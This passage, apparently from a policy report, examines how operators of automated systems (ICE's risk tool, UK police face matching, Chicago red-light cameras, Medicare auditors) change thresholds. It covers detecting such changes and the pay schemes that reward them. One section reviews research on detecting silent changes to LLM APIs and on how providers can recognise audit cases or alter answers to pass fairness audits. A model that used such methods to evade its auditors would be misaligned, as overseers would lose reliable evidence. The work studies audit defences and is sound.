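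ICE has since tried to widen mandatory detention itself. In July 2025 it issued new guidance on its authority to detain (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*). By September 2026 hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the "mandatory detention" policy, and the Supreme Court was expected to make the final ruling (Villagran, 2026, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*).

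It is unclear how much ICE relies on the RCA in 2026. In the versions that Evans and Koulish studied, the tool recommended detention for most people in the mandatory categories whatever their risk scores. If it still works that way, moving more people into those categories makes the scores irrelevant for most of them, without any change to the tool's points or cut-offs.

### What a face-match threshold does

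British police use the Police National Database to compare a picture of a suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs. Face-matching software scores each photograph for similarity to the picture, and the system suggests it as a possible match only if the score reaches a threshold.

Even a very small error rate produces many false matches in a database of this size. Suppose the chance that a photograph of an unrelated person reaches the threshold is 1 in 20 million. With 19 million photographs, a search will produce an average of 0.95 false matches, and about 61% of searches will produce at least one. If a higher threshold cuts the chance to 1 in 200 million, only about 9% will. The higher threshold will also miss some genuine matches, especially when the suspect's picture is dark or blurred. (These rates are invented, and the calculation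 treats each comparison as independent.)

The same threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. If the software tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of unrelated Black women than to pairs of unrelated white women, more of the Black women's photographs will reach the threshold and be falsely matched. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group, especially the groups that had the most.

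### The threshold police raised for a month

In September 2024 the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the system for the Home Office, reported that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's police forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads".

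*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, made these events public in December 2025. The council's documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the higher threshold would have left about 30,000 more searches a year without a possible match.

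The link between the goal and the change is better documented here than in most of the earlier cases. The police chiefs wrote in their papers that the higher threshold greatly reduced bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and that forces had complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The council therefore knew that the higher threshold reduced bias and dropped it to get more leads. No money was involved, and finding suspects is a legitimate aim.

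The papers do not establish that the police lost many good leads. Judging searches by how often they return a possible match means counting wrong faces as successes, just as Robodebt's managers counted false debts as savings. Under the higher threshold, 42 of every 100 searches stopped returning anything. If most of those had produced only strangers, the change mainly spared police wasted work, but if many had included the right person, the loss was serious and would have harmed some victims of crime. The council could have estimated this by rerunning, at both thresholds, past searches where police later identified the suspect, but Wilding and Boffey report no such test.

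The laboratory's later study, published by the Home Office in December 2025, found that at certain settings the system produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. It also found significantly higher error rates for Black and Asian people in general. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances". But it and the police chiefs' council refused to say which threshold police were using, so outsiders could not tell whether everyday searches fell within those circumstances.

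A ratio of 100 also doesn't show how common the errors are. The error rates could be 10% for searches for Black women and 0.1% for searches for white women, or both could be a hundred times lower. The disparity would be equally unfair either way, but the number of people wrongly suggested as suspects would be very different.

### Human review and the replacement software

The Home Office replied that there was "human involvement in every step" and that police would take no further action until trained officers had carefully reviewed the results. This defence is stronger for face matching than for ICE's tool, because an officer can compare two faces directly but cannot see whether someone will abscond. The police chiefs' papers recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

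Review is difficult, however, because the software searches 19 million faces for those that look most like the suspect. Some innocent people will resemble the suspect closely enough to fool a careful officer. Police may also question a person before they discover the mistake, and nobody knows how often this has happened. The Home Office could support its claim by publishing how often officers reject suggested matches for each group. If they reject false matches of Black women as reliably as those of white women, review removes much of the harm, although officers will still spend more time looking at innocent Black women.

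Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the Home Office publicly acknowledged it. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, responded that meaningful oversight requires "transparency and the timely publication of relevant research". He asked the Home Office to consider how it would keep regulators informed about risks of bias in future. The rules for changing such systems could make this a duty.

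The Home Office had by then bought a replacement algorithm. It said independent tests had found "no statistically significant bias", and it planned further testing in early 2026 before police began using the software that year. Unlike a higher threshold, a better algorithm could reduce false matches without losing genuine ones. But a test with too few people from each group can miss a real difference between them, and its results apply only to the thresholds tested. Police forces that want more leads will still have a reason to ask for a lower threshold in the new software.

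## Detecting a changed setting from the outside

The Home Office would not say which face-match threshold British police were using, and ICE released the rules of its risk tool only after a lawsuit. Outsiders usually have to infer a changed setting from its results, such as how many people the system flags and what happens when those people object.

### Why appeals, records and audits miss changes

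Few errors reach an appeal. Chicago's vehicle owners contested so few red-light citations from 2007 to 2013 that hearing officers overturned only 0.44% of the citations the city issued. The low trigger speed at 119th and Halsted produced 1,618 extra citations. At the 2011 contest rate of 4.2%, owners would have contested about 68 of them. Chicago assigns hearings randomly among 50 to 60 officers, so a typical officer would have seen one or two. The officers would have had little reason to overturn these citations, because they decide whether the car ran the light and don't consider whether someone changed the camera.

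Maintenance records could show who changed a setting, but they are easy to lose. Redflex's contracts required it to keep program records for years after the city's last payment, yet some disappeared when Xerox wiped the computers at the intersections. Redflex's data on violations survived, including the date, time, lane and speed of each one.

A one-off accuracy audit tests only the setting in use that day, so an operator can change it after passing. Repeated checks can also fail. Redflex technicians were supposed to verify the trigger speed as part of a monthly checklist, but the low setting at 119th and Halsted was not reported in the May 2011 check.

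### A break in the flag rate

Comparing the flag rate before and after a date takes only dated counts of flags and of cases handled. In an invented example, a benefits agency handles 2,000 claims a week and flags those that score 60 or more. It flags 400 of 8,000 claims (5%) in one four-week period and 520 of 8,000 (6.5%) in the next. A standard test for whether chance could explain the rise is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

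where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flag rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of claims, and *p* is the rate for both periods together. Here *z* is 0.015/0.0037, or about 4.1. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 20,000 comparisons.

Those odds apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. Chicago had 384 cameras, and testing each one every day would produce about seven false alarms a year. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but holidays, bad weather and batches of similar claims make real counts more variable and false alarms more common.

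Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, the agency may not have touched its threshold. The table shows two ways to reach 520 flags.

| Score | First four weeks | Next four weeks, if the agency lowers the threshold to 50 | Next four weeks, if riskier claims arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 150 | 152 | 195 |
| 60–79 | 250 | 247 | 325 |
| 50–59 | 0 | 121 | 0 |
| All flagged claims | 400 | 520 | 520 |

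The same problem arises in real data from Facebook's news feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the November 2020 US election. Meta, Facebook's owner, made 63 temporary changes to the feed around that time to limit false claims of voter fraud, so these changes are a plausible cause. But a surge of misinformation around the election may have exaggerated the drop, and the public does not know exactly when Meta made most of the changes.

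The drop also casts doubt on an experiment running on Facebook at the time, which found that the feed algorithm showed users 40.9% less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did. Some of that difference may have come from the temporary settings.

### Cases beyond the old threshold

In the invented example, the 121 flagged claims with scores from 50 to 59 show that the threshold was lowered, because the old setting would have flagged none of them. This test requires the score or measurement of each flagged case, but not the number of cases handled.

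Chicago eventually found the low trigger speed in Redflex's data, which showed about 30 citations a day for cars travelling below 15 mph between 29 April and 20 June 2011. Anyone who had sorted the citations by speed in early May could have spotted the problem.

New equipment can produce the same pattern without making enforcement stricter. After Chicago's switch to radar, citations at 13 and 14 mph could appear even if the new trigger speed was equivalent to the old one. The test can also miss a real change, such as when the agency gives more weight to a risk factor but leaves the threshold at 60. More people will then score above 60, but nobody below it will be flagged.

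Outsiders can also date a change by finding when a system stopped producing a particular output. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) analyses 20,433 decisions from ICE's New York office. The risk tool recommended bond in 21% of cases up to 13 February 2015 and in none of the 11,185 cases after that. It recommended release in about 5% of cases up to 5 June 2017, then stopped. Hausman considers the three later release recommendations in the records to be data errors. All three are from one day in 2019 and are for people with a high flight risk.

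If 5% of cases normally receive a release recommendation, the chance that 92 in a row receive none is about 1%. The New York office decided about eight cases a day, so someone with live access to its records would have had strong evidence of the change in under two weeks. Hausman worked from spreadsheets that ICE produced in response to a freedom of information request, and finished the analysis more than two and a half years after the change.

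A before-and-after comparison can easily misdate a change, as the same records show. The New York office released 26% of people in 2014, 6% in 2015 and 2% in 2017, so most of the fall came around the time of the February 2015 changes to the tool. Yet the averages for before and after June 2017 seem to place the fall in 2017. The number of cases halved between 2014 and 2015, so the office may also have been arresting different people. The 2017 change is clearer among people the tool rated low on both risks. The office released 42% of them in 2016 and 3% in 2018. Regression discontinuity in time, the method described earlier, reduces the risk of misdating a change.

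### Chicago's early warning system

After the scandal over unexplained ticket spikes, Chicago and Xerox developed an early warning system. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, it was meant to send an alert whenever a camera's daily violations differed significantly from its average over the previous 60 days. The system also tracked traffic and the violation rate.

Suppose a camera normally records 10 violations a day, and the system sends an alert when the count is more than 50% above the trailing average. (The 50% is invented, and the example ignores random variation.) A changed setting then doubles the count to 20.

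| Day since the change | Violations | Average of the previous 60 days | Alert if above | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.0 | 15.0 | Yes |
| 20 | 20 | 13.2 | 19.8 | Yes |
| 21 | 20 | 13.3 | 20.0 | No |
| 61 | 20 | 20.0 | 30.0 | No |

The system flags the jump immediately, but the alerts stop if nobody acts within 20 days. After 60 days, the higher count has become the baseline. If someone then restored the old setting, the system would flag the drop to 10 as an anomaly.

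A gradual change may never trigger an alert. If violations rise by 1% a day, each day's count is only about 33% above the trailing average, even though the count doubles every ten weeks. An operator could avoid an alert by changing the setting in small steps.

A lower alert level would catch slower changes but produce more false alarms. If a camera's daily count averages 10 and varies at random, it will exceed 15 on about one day in twenty. Across 384 cameras, that is about 19 false alarms a day.

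A better remedy is to add a comparison with a period that does not move forward every day. Xerox's twice-weekly reports compared the month's violations so far with those from the same month a year earlier, which would reveal a gradual change and keep a lasting jump visible for a year. An overseer could also compare every month with the period just after it approved the settings. Later changes to the settings would never become part of that baseline, but it would become less useful over the years as traffic or claims changed for other reasons.

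Outsiders can run some of these checks too. In September 2014 Chicago began posting each camera's daily violations online, with a delay of about two weeks. A resident can find a jump in violations from these totals, but cannot tell from them alone whether traffic caused it or the camera started to catch slower cars.

### A rising overturn rate

A lower threshold flags weaker cases, so reviewers should overturn a larger share of contested flags. In the benefits example, suppose people contest 5% of flags, and reviewers overturn 10% of contested flags with scores of 60 or more and 30% of those with lower scores. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 would raise the overturn rate from 10% to about 15%.

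Contested cases accumulate slowly. The agency would have about 20 from the four weeks before the change, with perhaps two reversals, and 26 from the four weeks after it, with perhaps four. Chance could easily produce that difference. An overseer would need roughly 790 contested cases from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the reversal rate at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many after the change would take more than two years, whereas the flag rate showed the change in four weeks.

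Chicago had enough appeals to show a trend. Hearing officers overturned 6.2% of contested citations from 2008 and 12.1% of those from 2012. Over the same period, the share of citations that owners contested fell from 5.2% to 4.0%. A drop in hopeless appeals would raise the overturn rate without any change to the cameras, but it cannot fully explain the increase, because the number of successful challenges rose by 67% while the number of citations rose by only 12%. The cause could be weaker citations, more lenient hearing officers or better-prepared drivers. Starting from 2008 exaggerates the trend, because the overturn rate was 8.0% in 2007.

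The overturn rate can also stay flat after a real change if reviewers adopt the operator's new standard. If Chicago had persuaded all its hearing officers to accept 2.9-second yellow lights, that rule would not have affected the overturn rate.

### Resubmitting the same cases

An outsider who can submit cases can submit the same set at intervals and compare the decisions. Because the cases stay the same, changes in the real caseload cannot affect the result.

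The most useful test claims score close to the threshold. If an agency lowers its threshold from 60 to 50, a test claim that scores 55 will get a different decision, but one that scores 90 will not. Test claims spaced five points apart will reveal any shift of five points or more.

Outsiders can find the threshold without seeing the scores if they can vary one fact, such as declared income. Suppose the decision flips somewhere in a $1,024 range. By repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the flip, they can locate it to within a dollar in ten queries. If the decision flips at a different income next month, something in the system has changed.

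Researchers have developed this approach furthest for large language models that companies rent out online. The provider can replace such a model without telling its customers, so an agency that uses one in a decision system could see its results change even though its own staff changed nothing.

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 language-model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the most likely next pieces of text. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the researchers compared averages. In laboratory tests, ten responses from each period were enough to distinguish most altered models from the originals, sometimes after a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared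 with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers found nine changes across 14 services at one provider. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace return these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected changes to a model using only the text it returns. They looked for prompts to which the model gives two or more different answers when asked repeatedly, because a tiny change to the model usually makes it give only one of them. They recorded 50 answers to each prompt as a reference. Each check then took 15 queries, with five prompts sent three times each.

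A simplified calculation shows why five prompts, each sent three times, can be enough to detect a change. If an unchanged model gives two answers to a prompt with equal probability, it will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. It will do this on all five prompts in only one of 1,024 checks. A model that has settled on one answer to each prompt will do it in every check. The researchers watched 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They found suitable prompts for only 78% of the services they tested, so the method does not work everywhere.

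An auditor who holds a copy of the approved model can compare its answers with those of the live service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this approach to detect when a provider has replaced a model or compressed it to save money.

Sending test cases to a public agency is harder, because submitting an invented benefit claim could be a crime. An auditor would usually need the operator's cooperation or a regulator's order. The results can also be misleading. If the agency flags the top *k* claims, the same test claim may get a different answer only because the other claims have changed. And if the test cases go only through the software, the auditor will not detect new instructions to human reviewers.

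### Operators that recognise the test

An operator that knows which cases are tests can treat them differently. In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's public Ad Library to check how well the company was removing scam advertisements. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams they found. The stated aim in internal documents was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

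Meta replied that it also removed these advertisements from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. The deletions did help users, but once Meta was cleaning up the regulators' own searches, regulators could no longer use the results to judge how common scams were elsewhere. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify all advertisers. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Japan did not impose the requirement, although nobody has shown that the cleaner search results were the reason.

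Altering a few answers can be enough to pass an audit. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who checks whether a model approves two groups at similar rates. With 400 test cases split evenly between the groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of excess difference by altering two answers. By the same reasoning, an operator could hide a one-point rise in its overall flag rate by altering four of the 400 answers.

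The auditor can include a few cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes one of those answers, the auditor catches it. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

where *m* is the number of altered answers, *n* is the number of test cases, *k* is the number of known cases, and *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a known case. With two altered answers, five known cases and *q* at 0.8, the chance is only 2%.

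Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer a much larger set, such as 2,000 cases, while a cryptographic method hides which 400 the auditor reads. By their formula, the provider would need to alter 220 answers to be 95% sure of passing, and the auditor's chance of catching it would rise to 37%. But the 220 comes from a cautious bound, and a provider that accepted a 50% chance of passing would need to alter only about ten. In their calculations for three real datasets, hiding the test cases often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance stayed very small where one group made up only 8% of the cases.

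An operator that uses its old threshold for an entire audit runs a bigger risk of being caught. Every case between the old and new thresholds would get one answer in the audit and another in ordinary use, so a few known cases in that range would reveal the change.

The operator can also change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a company can then make its model while still giving the same answer in every audited case. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each and the company approves half of each group. It could widen the gap in approval rates by approving the 500 people it had rejected in one group and rejecting the 500 it had approved in the other. If the auditor had checked 400 of those 1,000 decisions, the company could still create a gap of up to 60 percentage points, compared with 20 if the auditor had checked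 800.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that the company can change any decision independently. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps. A lowered threshold is also easier to detect than a model tailored in this way, because it changes the decision for everyone between the old and new values, including any test cases there.

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by sending realistic cases through the ordinary channel and replacing some of them each time. They can also check the results against private knowledge of what the right answers should be. But *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

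### From a break to its cause

None of these tests can show why a system changed. The letter "x" gets different probabilities after retraining, but also after a provider compresses the model or moves it to new hardware. Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes in 2026, and a provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

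The operator usually holds the data and can stop sharing it. Bagchi and colleagues relied on a dataset that Meta, as of September 2024, had not updated since 2022.

If penalty notices state the measured speed or score, a drivers' or claimants' group can pool them and look for penalties that the old threshold would not have triggered. Finding none is only weak evidence that the threshold is unchanged, since the people affected may not have sent in their notices. The group also cannot calculate the flag rate, because it doesn't know how many people the system checked but did not flag.

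Once outsiders have a date for the change, they can check whether a new contract, savings target or piece of equipment was introduced shortly before it. They still need the operator's internal documents or a change log to learn who changed the setting and why. Ideally, a cryptographic commitment would protect the log by exposing later edits.

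## Paying operators so that the setting earns them nothing

Outsiders who detect a changed setting usually do so late, and they still have to show why the operator changed it. A government can reduce the operator's incentive to change the setting in the first place by changing what the operator earns. In the threshold formula, that means lowering *r*, the amount the operator earns per flagged case, or raising β, the share of the harm from wrong decisions that the operator bears.

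### Bans on paying per ticket

A law that requires flat fees brings a camera vendor's *r* to zero. California passed one after a court case in San Diego. Lawyers for 292 drivers objected that the contractor took $70 of each $271 fine, and the city lost and switched to a flat rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Traffic Cameras Spur Conflict Lawsuits*. The state law banned paying vendors by the number of tickets or a share of the revenue, as *California Cities Violate Flat Rate Contract Law* recounts.

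Many cities got around the law with "cost neutrality" clauses. PIRG explains that under these contracts the city owes a monthly fee but can delay payment when tickets bring in too little to cover it. Suppose the fee is $5,000 and the city receives $100 per ticket. If the city never makes up a shortfall, the vendor earns $100 more for each of the first 50 tickets and nothing more for later ones. Its *r* is high at quiet cameras and zero at busy ones, so the vendor gains most from a stricter setting at the cameras where the fewest drivers run the light. An appellate court in Orange County dismissed one driver's ticket because Fullerton had issued it under such a clause.

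Maryland's ban on per-ticket pay failed because it applied only when a contractor "operates" a speed camera system. Montgomery County and three municipalities still paid their contractor $16.25 per ticket. Drivers sued, but a state appeals court left them without redress in 2011, according to The Truth About Cars' *Maryland Court* (2011). The Maryland General Assembly's *HB929* (2014) extended the ban to more contracts. Conduit Street's *General Assembly Passes Speed Camera Reform Legislation* (2014) reported that a parallel bill let existing per-ticket contracts continue for up to three years. Florida has banned per-violation pay for school bus cameras, but The Capitolist found that one school district's contract still appeared to conflict with the new law. The district denied that the contract was illegal.

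Washington, DC, had no such ban and moved from a flat fee to pay that rose with the number of tickets. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the city replaced a monthly fee of $759,992 with $651,735 plus $23,000 for every 2,500 tickets above 53,750. The vendor would earn less than before unless it issued at least 66,250 tickets a month, and city officials projected as many as 130,750.

Even if a vendor is paid a flat fee and earns nothing from an extra ticket, its contract can still discourage a city from correcting a setting or being lenient. Government Technology described contracts in four Californian cities under which the city could have faced financial penalties for lengthening its yellow lights. In a fifth, Walnut, the city risked a penalty if it waived more than 10% of the violations its cameras recorded.

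These bans also don't affect the city's own *r*. In 2007, San Diego planned a new camera programme that it intended to be "cost neutral" (City of San Diego, 2007). Police officers reviewed the violations and issued the tickets, which kept the vendor from deciding cases, but the officers worked for a city that expected the programme to pay for itself.

### England's safety cameras

England has tried both letting camera operators keep fines and sending the money elsewhere. In the 1990s, fines went to the Treasury while police forces had to pay for the cameras, so each case cost the police money and their *r* was negative. In the earlier example, an operator that feels the full benefit and harm has a threshold of 0.75, which rises to 0.80 if each case also costs it 20.

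In practice, lack of money mostly limited the number of cameras. *Safety Cameras in Great Britain* describes a 1996 evaluation in which the net benefit of speed cameras was five times the investment in the first year and more than 25 times after five years. Police were still slow to install them because they lacked the resources.

In 1998 the government decided that fines could pay for cameras and their running costs, and chose eight pilot areas. Hunt, Evans and Rowling, in *The speed camera hypothecation pilot*, explain that each area had to keep its spending within its projected fine revenue and was expected to reduce speeds and casualties. Any surplus went to the Treasury rather than to the local partnerships that ran the cameras. The partnerships' *r* was therefore positive only until they had covered their costs, much like a vendor's under a cost-neutral contract. Unlike the vendor,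 they also had to show that the roads were becoming safer.

The arrangement ended in 2007. According to TransportXtra's *Darling announces end of hypothecation but not necessarily SCPs* (2006), the transport secretary, Alistair Darling, said the programme was "more mature" and that some partnerships wanted few or no new sites. He did not give wrongful tickets as the reason. Farr (2007) reported in *Camera project axed* that partnerships had been receiving grants equal to the fines they expected to collect. From April 2007, councils instead received a general road safety grant based on need and the quality of their plans.

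Three years later, central government stopped funding new fixed cameras. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, then asked all 38 English partnerships what had changed between 2010 and 2012. *Mixed fortunes for speed cameras* (TransportXtra, 2012) reported that many had kept their cameras largely intact, while others had cut enforcement significantly. These cuts came after partnerships lost a grant, not directly after they lost the fines, so an operator can probably do without fine revenue if someone else pays for the cameras. None of these accounts compares partnerships' ticketing thresholds before and after 2007, so they cannot show whether the old funding had lowered them.

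The incentive also returned through speed awareness courses, which police can offer some drivers instead of a fine. According to Road Safety GB's *Digital revolution for safety cameras*, fines still went to the Treasury, but police forces and partnerships kept the course fees. About 1.8 million drivers had attended a course since January 2010. A rule that removes fines from an operator's budget therefore also has to cover any fees the operator can charge instead.

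### Returning the fee after a successful appeal

Medicare's recovery audit contractors review claims that Medicare has already paid and reclaim money from hospitals and other providers. US law requires Medicare to pay these contractors a share of what they recover, while Medicare pays its other review contractors based on cost, according to GAO's *Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews* (2016). The share for hospital audits was 9% to 12.5%.

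The contractors must return their fee if a provider wins on appeal (a "clawback"). Under an early contract, a contractor that won the first appeal kept its fee even if it lost a later one. A newer CMS contract requires repayment after a loss "at any level of appeal". WISeR's contractors also lose their payment if an appeal succeeds.

Clawback makes *r* depend on whether somebody catches the error. If *f* is the fee and *a* is the share of wrong decisions that appeals overturn, the operator's threshold becomes

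*p* ≥ (β*h* − (1 − *a*)*f*) / (α*b* + β*h* + *af*)

This assumes that appeals never overturn a correct decision. The table uses the earlier example, with a fee of 20 and an operator that bears a tenth of the harm. The last column gives the extra penalty per overturned decision needed to bring the operator to the public's threshold of 0.75.

| Share of wrong decisions overturned | Threshold with clawback | Extra penalty needed |
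|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | No penalty would work |
| 10% | 0.09 | 3,480 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 1,147 |
| All | 0.20 | 330 |

Even perfect clawback leaves the threshold slightly below the 0.23 the same operator would choose with no fee. Clawback takes back the reward for a wrong decision but does not make the operator bear the harm.

Recovery auditors deal mostly with hospitals and companies, which are better able to appeal than welfare claimants are. In the 2013 financial year, providers appealed 30.7% of the claims on which auditors found an overpayment, and 18.1% of appealed claims were decided in the providers' favour, according to Snell, in *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*. The auditors therefore lost their fee on fewer than one in ten of these findings. For hospital claims, the overturn rate rose from 22% in 2015 to 38% in 2016, according to HFMA (2018), an association of healthcare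 finance professionals. Requiring auditors to return their fees on overturned findings did not prevent that rise, although the rate covers only decisions that hospitals appealed.

CMS also offers a bonus for accuracy. It expects the auditor of medical equipment and home health claims to lose fewer than 10% of first-level appeals, and adds 0.1 percentage points to the auditor's fee for each percentage point below 10%, according to AAPC's *Here's How RAC Reimbursement Works and Affects You*. An auditor with a 15% fee that never lost an appeal would earn 16%. It could earn the same extra money without becoming more accurate by recovering about 7% more. Reversals count against the bonus only if they resulted from the auditor misapplying CMS policy. In a court declaration, Mills (2018) explained that CMS had not tied incentives to rulings by administrative law judges, who hear later appeals, because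 those judges only have to give Medicare's guidance substantial deference.

### What contingent pay finds

The best argument for contingent pay is that it funds checks that would not otherwise happen. Medicare's earlier contractors worked within a fixed annual budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*. Recovery auditors are paid from the money they reclaim, so they need no separate budget.

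In 2011 Medicare began letting the audit firms challenge unnecessary hospital stays, and some firms were much more aggressive than others. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, estimated the effect of these audits by comparing neighbouring hospitals on either side of a border between two audit regions. Hospitals admitted 2% fewer patients where the share of admissions audited was one percentage point higher. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29, and about 90% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made.

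Hospitals might have responded to the audits by turning away patients who needed care. Shi tested this with a 2013 rule that exempted stays spanning two midnights. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to qualify for the exemption than those who arrived just before, so admitting them carried a higher risk of an audit. Florida hospitals responded by admitting fewer of the later arrivals, but those patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The data did not include deaths, so the test could have missed some harm. Hospitals also spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 Medicare saved, mostly in one-off costs.

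These results support auditing, but they do not show that the auditors had to work on commission. They were already paid on commission in 2010, when they did relatively few audits. The number of audits rose by 537% in two years after Medicare widened what they could review. Salaried auditors with the same powers and enough staff might have found the same errors, although Congress would have had to fund them up front.

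Some figures quoted in favour of contingent pay are weaker evidence than they seem, because they largely reflect the fee rate. A contractor that keeps 9% of what it recovers will always return about $11 per dollar of fees, however well it chooses its cases. The same problem affects the figure in Fierce Healthcare's *GAO recommends reinstituting RAC prepayment reviews*, which reports that auditors in a trial of reviews before payment recovered $14 for every dollar CMS paid them. Shi's estimate is more informative because it includes the care that audits deterred.

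Flat pay can also lead to neglect. Redflex, for example, had little financial reason to fix the broken detector in Chicago. But contingent pay can lead to a different kind of neglect, because it gives a contractor little reason to do unprofitable work. The Los Angeles Times' *Fee Dispute Halts Red-Light Camera Program in L.A.* (2001) reported that a contractor earning $60 per ticket had installed cameras at only eight of 16 promised intersections when it stopped the programme and demanded a flat fee. Medicare's auditors concentrated on expensive hospital stays, although CMS expected them to review every type of claim. According to JD Supra, GAO found that this focus matched the auditors' financial incentives.

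CMS has since kept the contingent fee but taken more control of what the auditors can review. Its *Statement of Work* (2025) limits them to topics CMS has approved. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) describes current topics as well defined, such as hip braces replaced too early. An auditor has less room to lower its standard of proof when checking whether a brace was replaced too early than when judging whether a patient needed a hospital bed. The tighter control may have reduced recoveries. The auditors identified $227.8 million in savings in the 2024 financial year, compared with $3.75 billion in corrected payments in 2013, though Medicare had also exempted many hospital stays and paused the programme in between.

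### Penalties for wrong decisions

Penalties raise β by making the operator bear more of the harm it causes. A 2014 fiscal note from the Maryland General Assembly describes a requirement that camera contractors pay damages if more than 5% of violations are erroneous. The Maryland General Assembly's *Article* on transportation counts an error only if it appears to come from a technical variable, such as a faulty measurement. A contractor that lowered the trigger speed and ticketed more people who really were speeding would owe no damages.

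In 2014, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, hired a company called Concentrix to check claims for tax credits, a benefit for low-income families. The contract combined several penalties. Concentrix earned a percentage of the savings, but nothing for decisions that were overturned. HMRC checked a random sample of decisions each month and cut the commission in proportion to the errors, so a mistake could cost Concentrix money even if the claimant never complained. HMRC could also charge Concentrix £240 for a case that HMRC staff had to redo.

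These terms did not prevent many wrong decisions. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017) found that Concentrix stopped or changed 108,000 awards. Claimants asked for a reconsideration in 42,000 of these cases and won about 35,000, which is 85% of contested decisions and 32% of all the awards Concentrix stopped or changed. Some of the original decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence available, because claimants could submit new documents at reconsideration. But many claimants had been unable to reach Concentrix by phone, and during annual renewals claimants had to prove their claims were correct.

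HMRC itself weakened the incentives. In October 2015, when savings were below forecast, it raised Concentrix's basic commission from 3.9% to 11%. When the contract ended a year later, it let Concentrix keep £6.9 million in payments for decisions that claimants had successfully challenged. HMRC, not Concentrix, compensated claimants, paying £86,815 in total, or about £2.50 for each overturned decision.

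MPs on the Public Accounts Committee blamed an "inappropriate payment-by-results model", among other failings. In a 2013 pilot, HMRC paid another company, Transactis, a fixed fee for similar checks, and only 70% of its decisions were accurate, which suggests the commission was not the only problem. *PAC slams HMRC for 'catastrophic' tax credits contract* (Public Finance, 2017) reported that HMRC defended the contract as a reasonable return, with £193 million saved for £32.5 million paid. That calculation leaves out the cost to families who went without payments, typically for six to eight weeks by Concentrix's own account.

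### Savings booked in advance

The government announced the plan in its 2013 Autumn Statement, and HMRC had expected the contract to save £1.03 billion. By March 2016 the forecast had fallen to £405 million. Concentrix said this was partly because there was less fraud and error to find. HMRC blamed a late start and said the company had worked on too few cases. If Concentrix was right, the higher commission rewarded it for pursuing weaker cases as the strong ones ran out.

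A budget that counts recoveries only once the money arrives would remove the extra *r* an operator gets from closing a gap. It would also make a bad decision easier to reverse and avoid the perverse incentive that Frans Weekers saw in treating a business case as a target.

The closest test of this approach is England's 2007 change, which replaced grants based on projected fines with grants based on need. It shows that a government can fund enforcement this way, but not whether decisions became more accurate. The approach also gives a finance ministry less reason to pay for checks, including good ones, because the ministry cannot count on any savings.

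### Operators that want more cases anyway

Pay reform will not deter an operator that wants more cases for reasons other than money, such as ICE or the British police forces that wanted more face matches. Removing the savings target from Robodebt would have made the scheme easier to stop, but ministers would still have wanted to look tough on welfare fraud.

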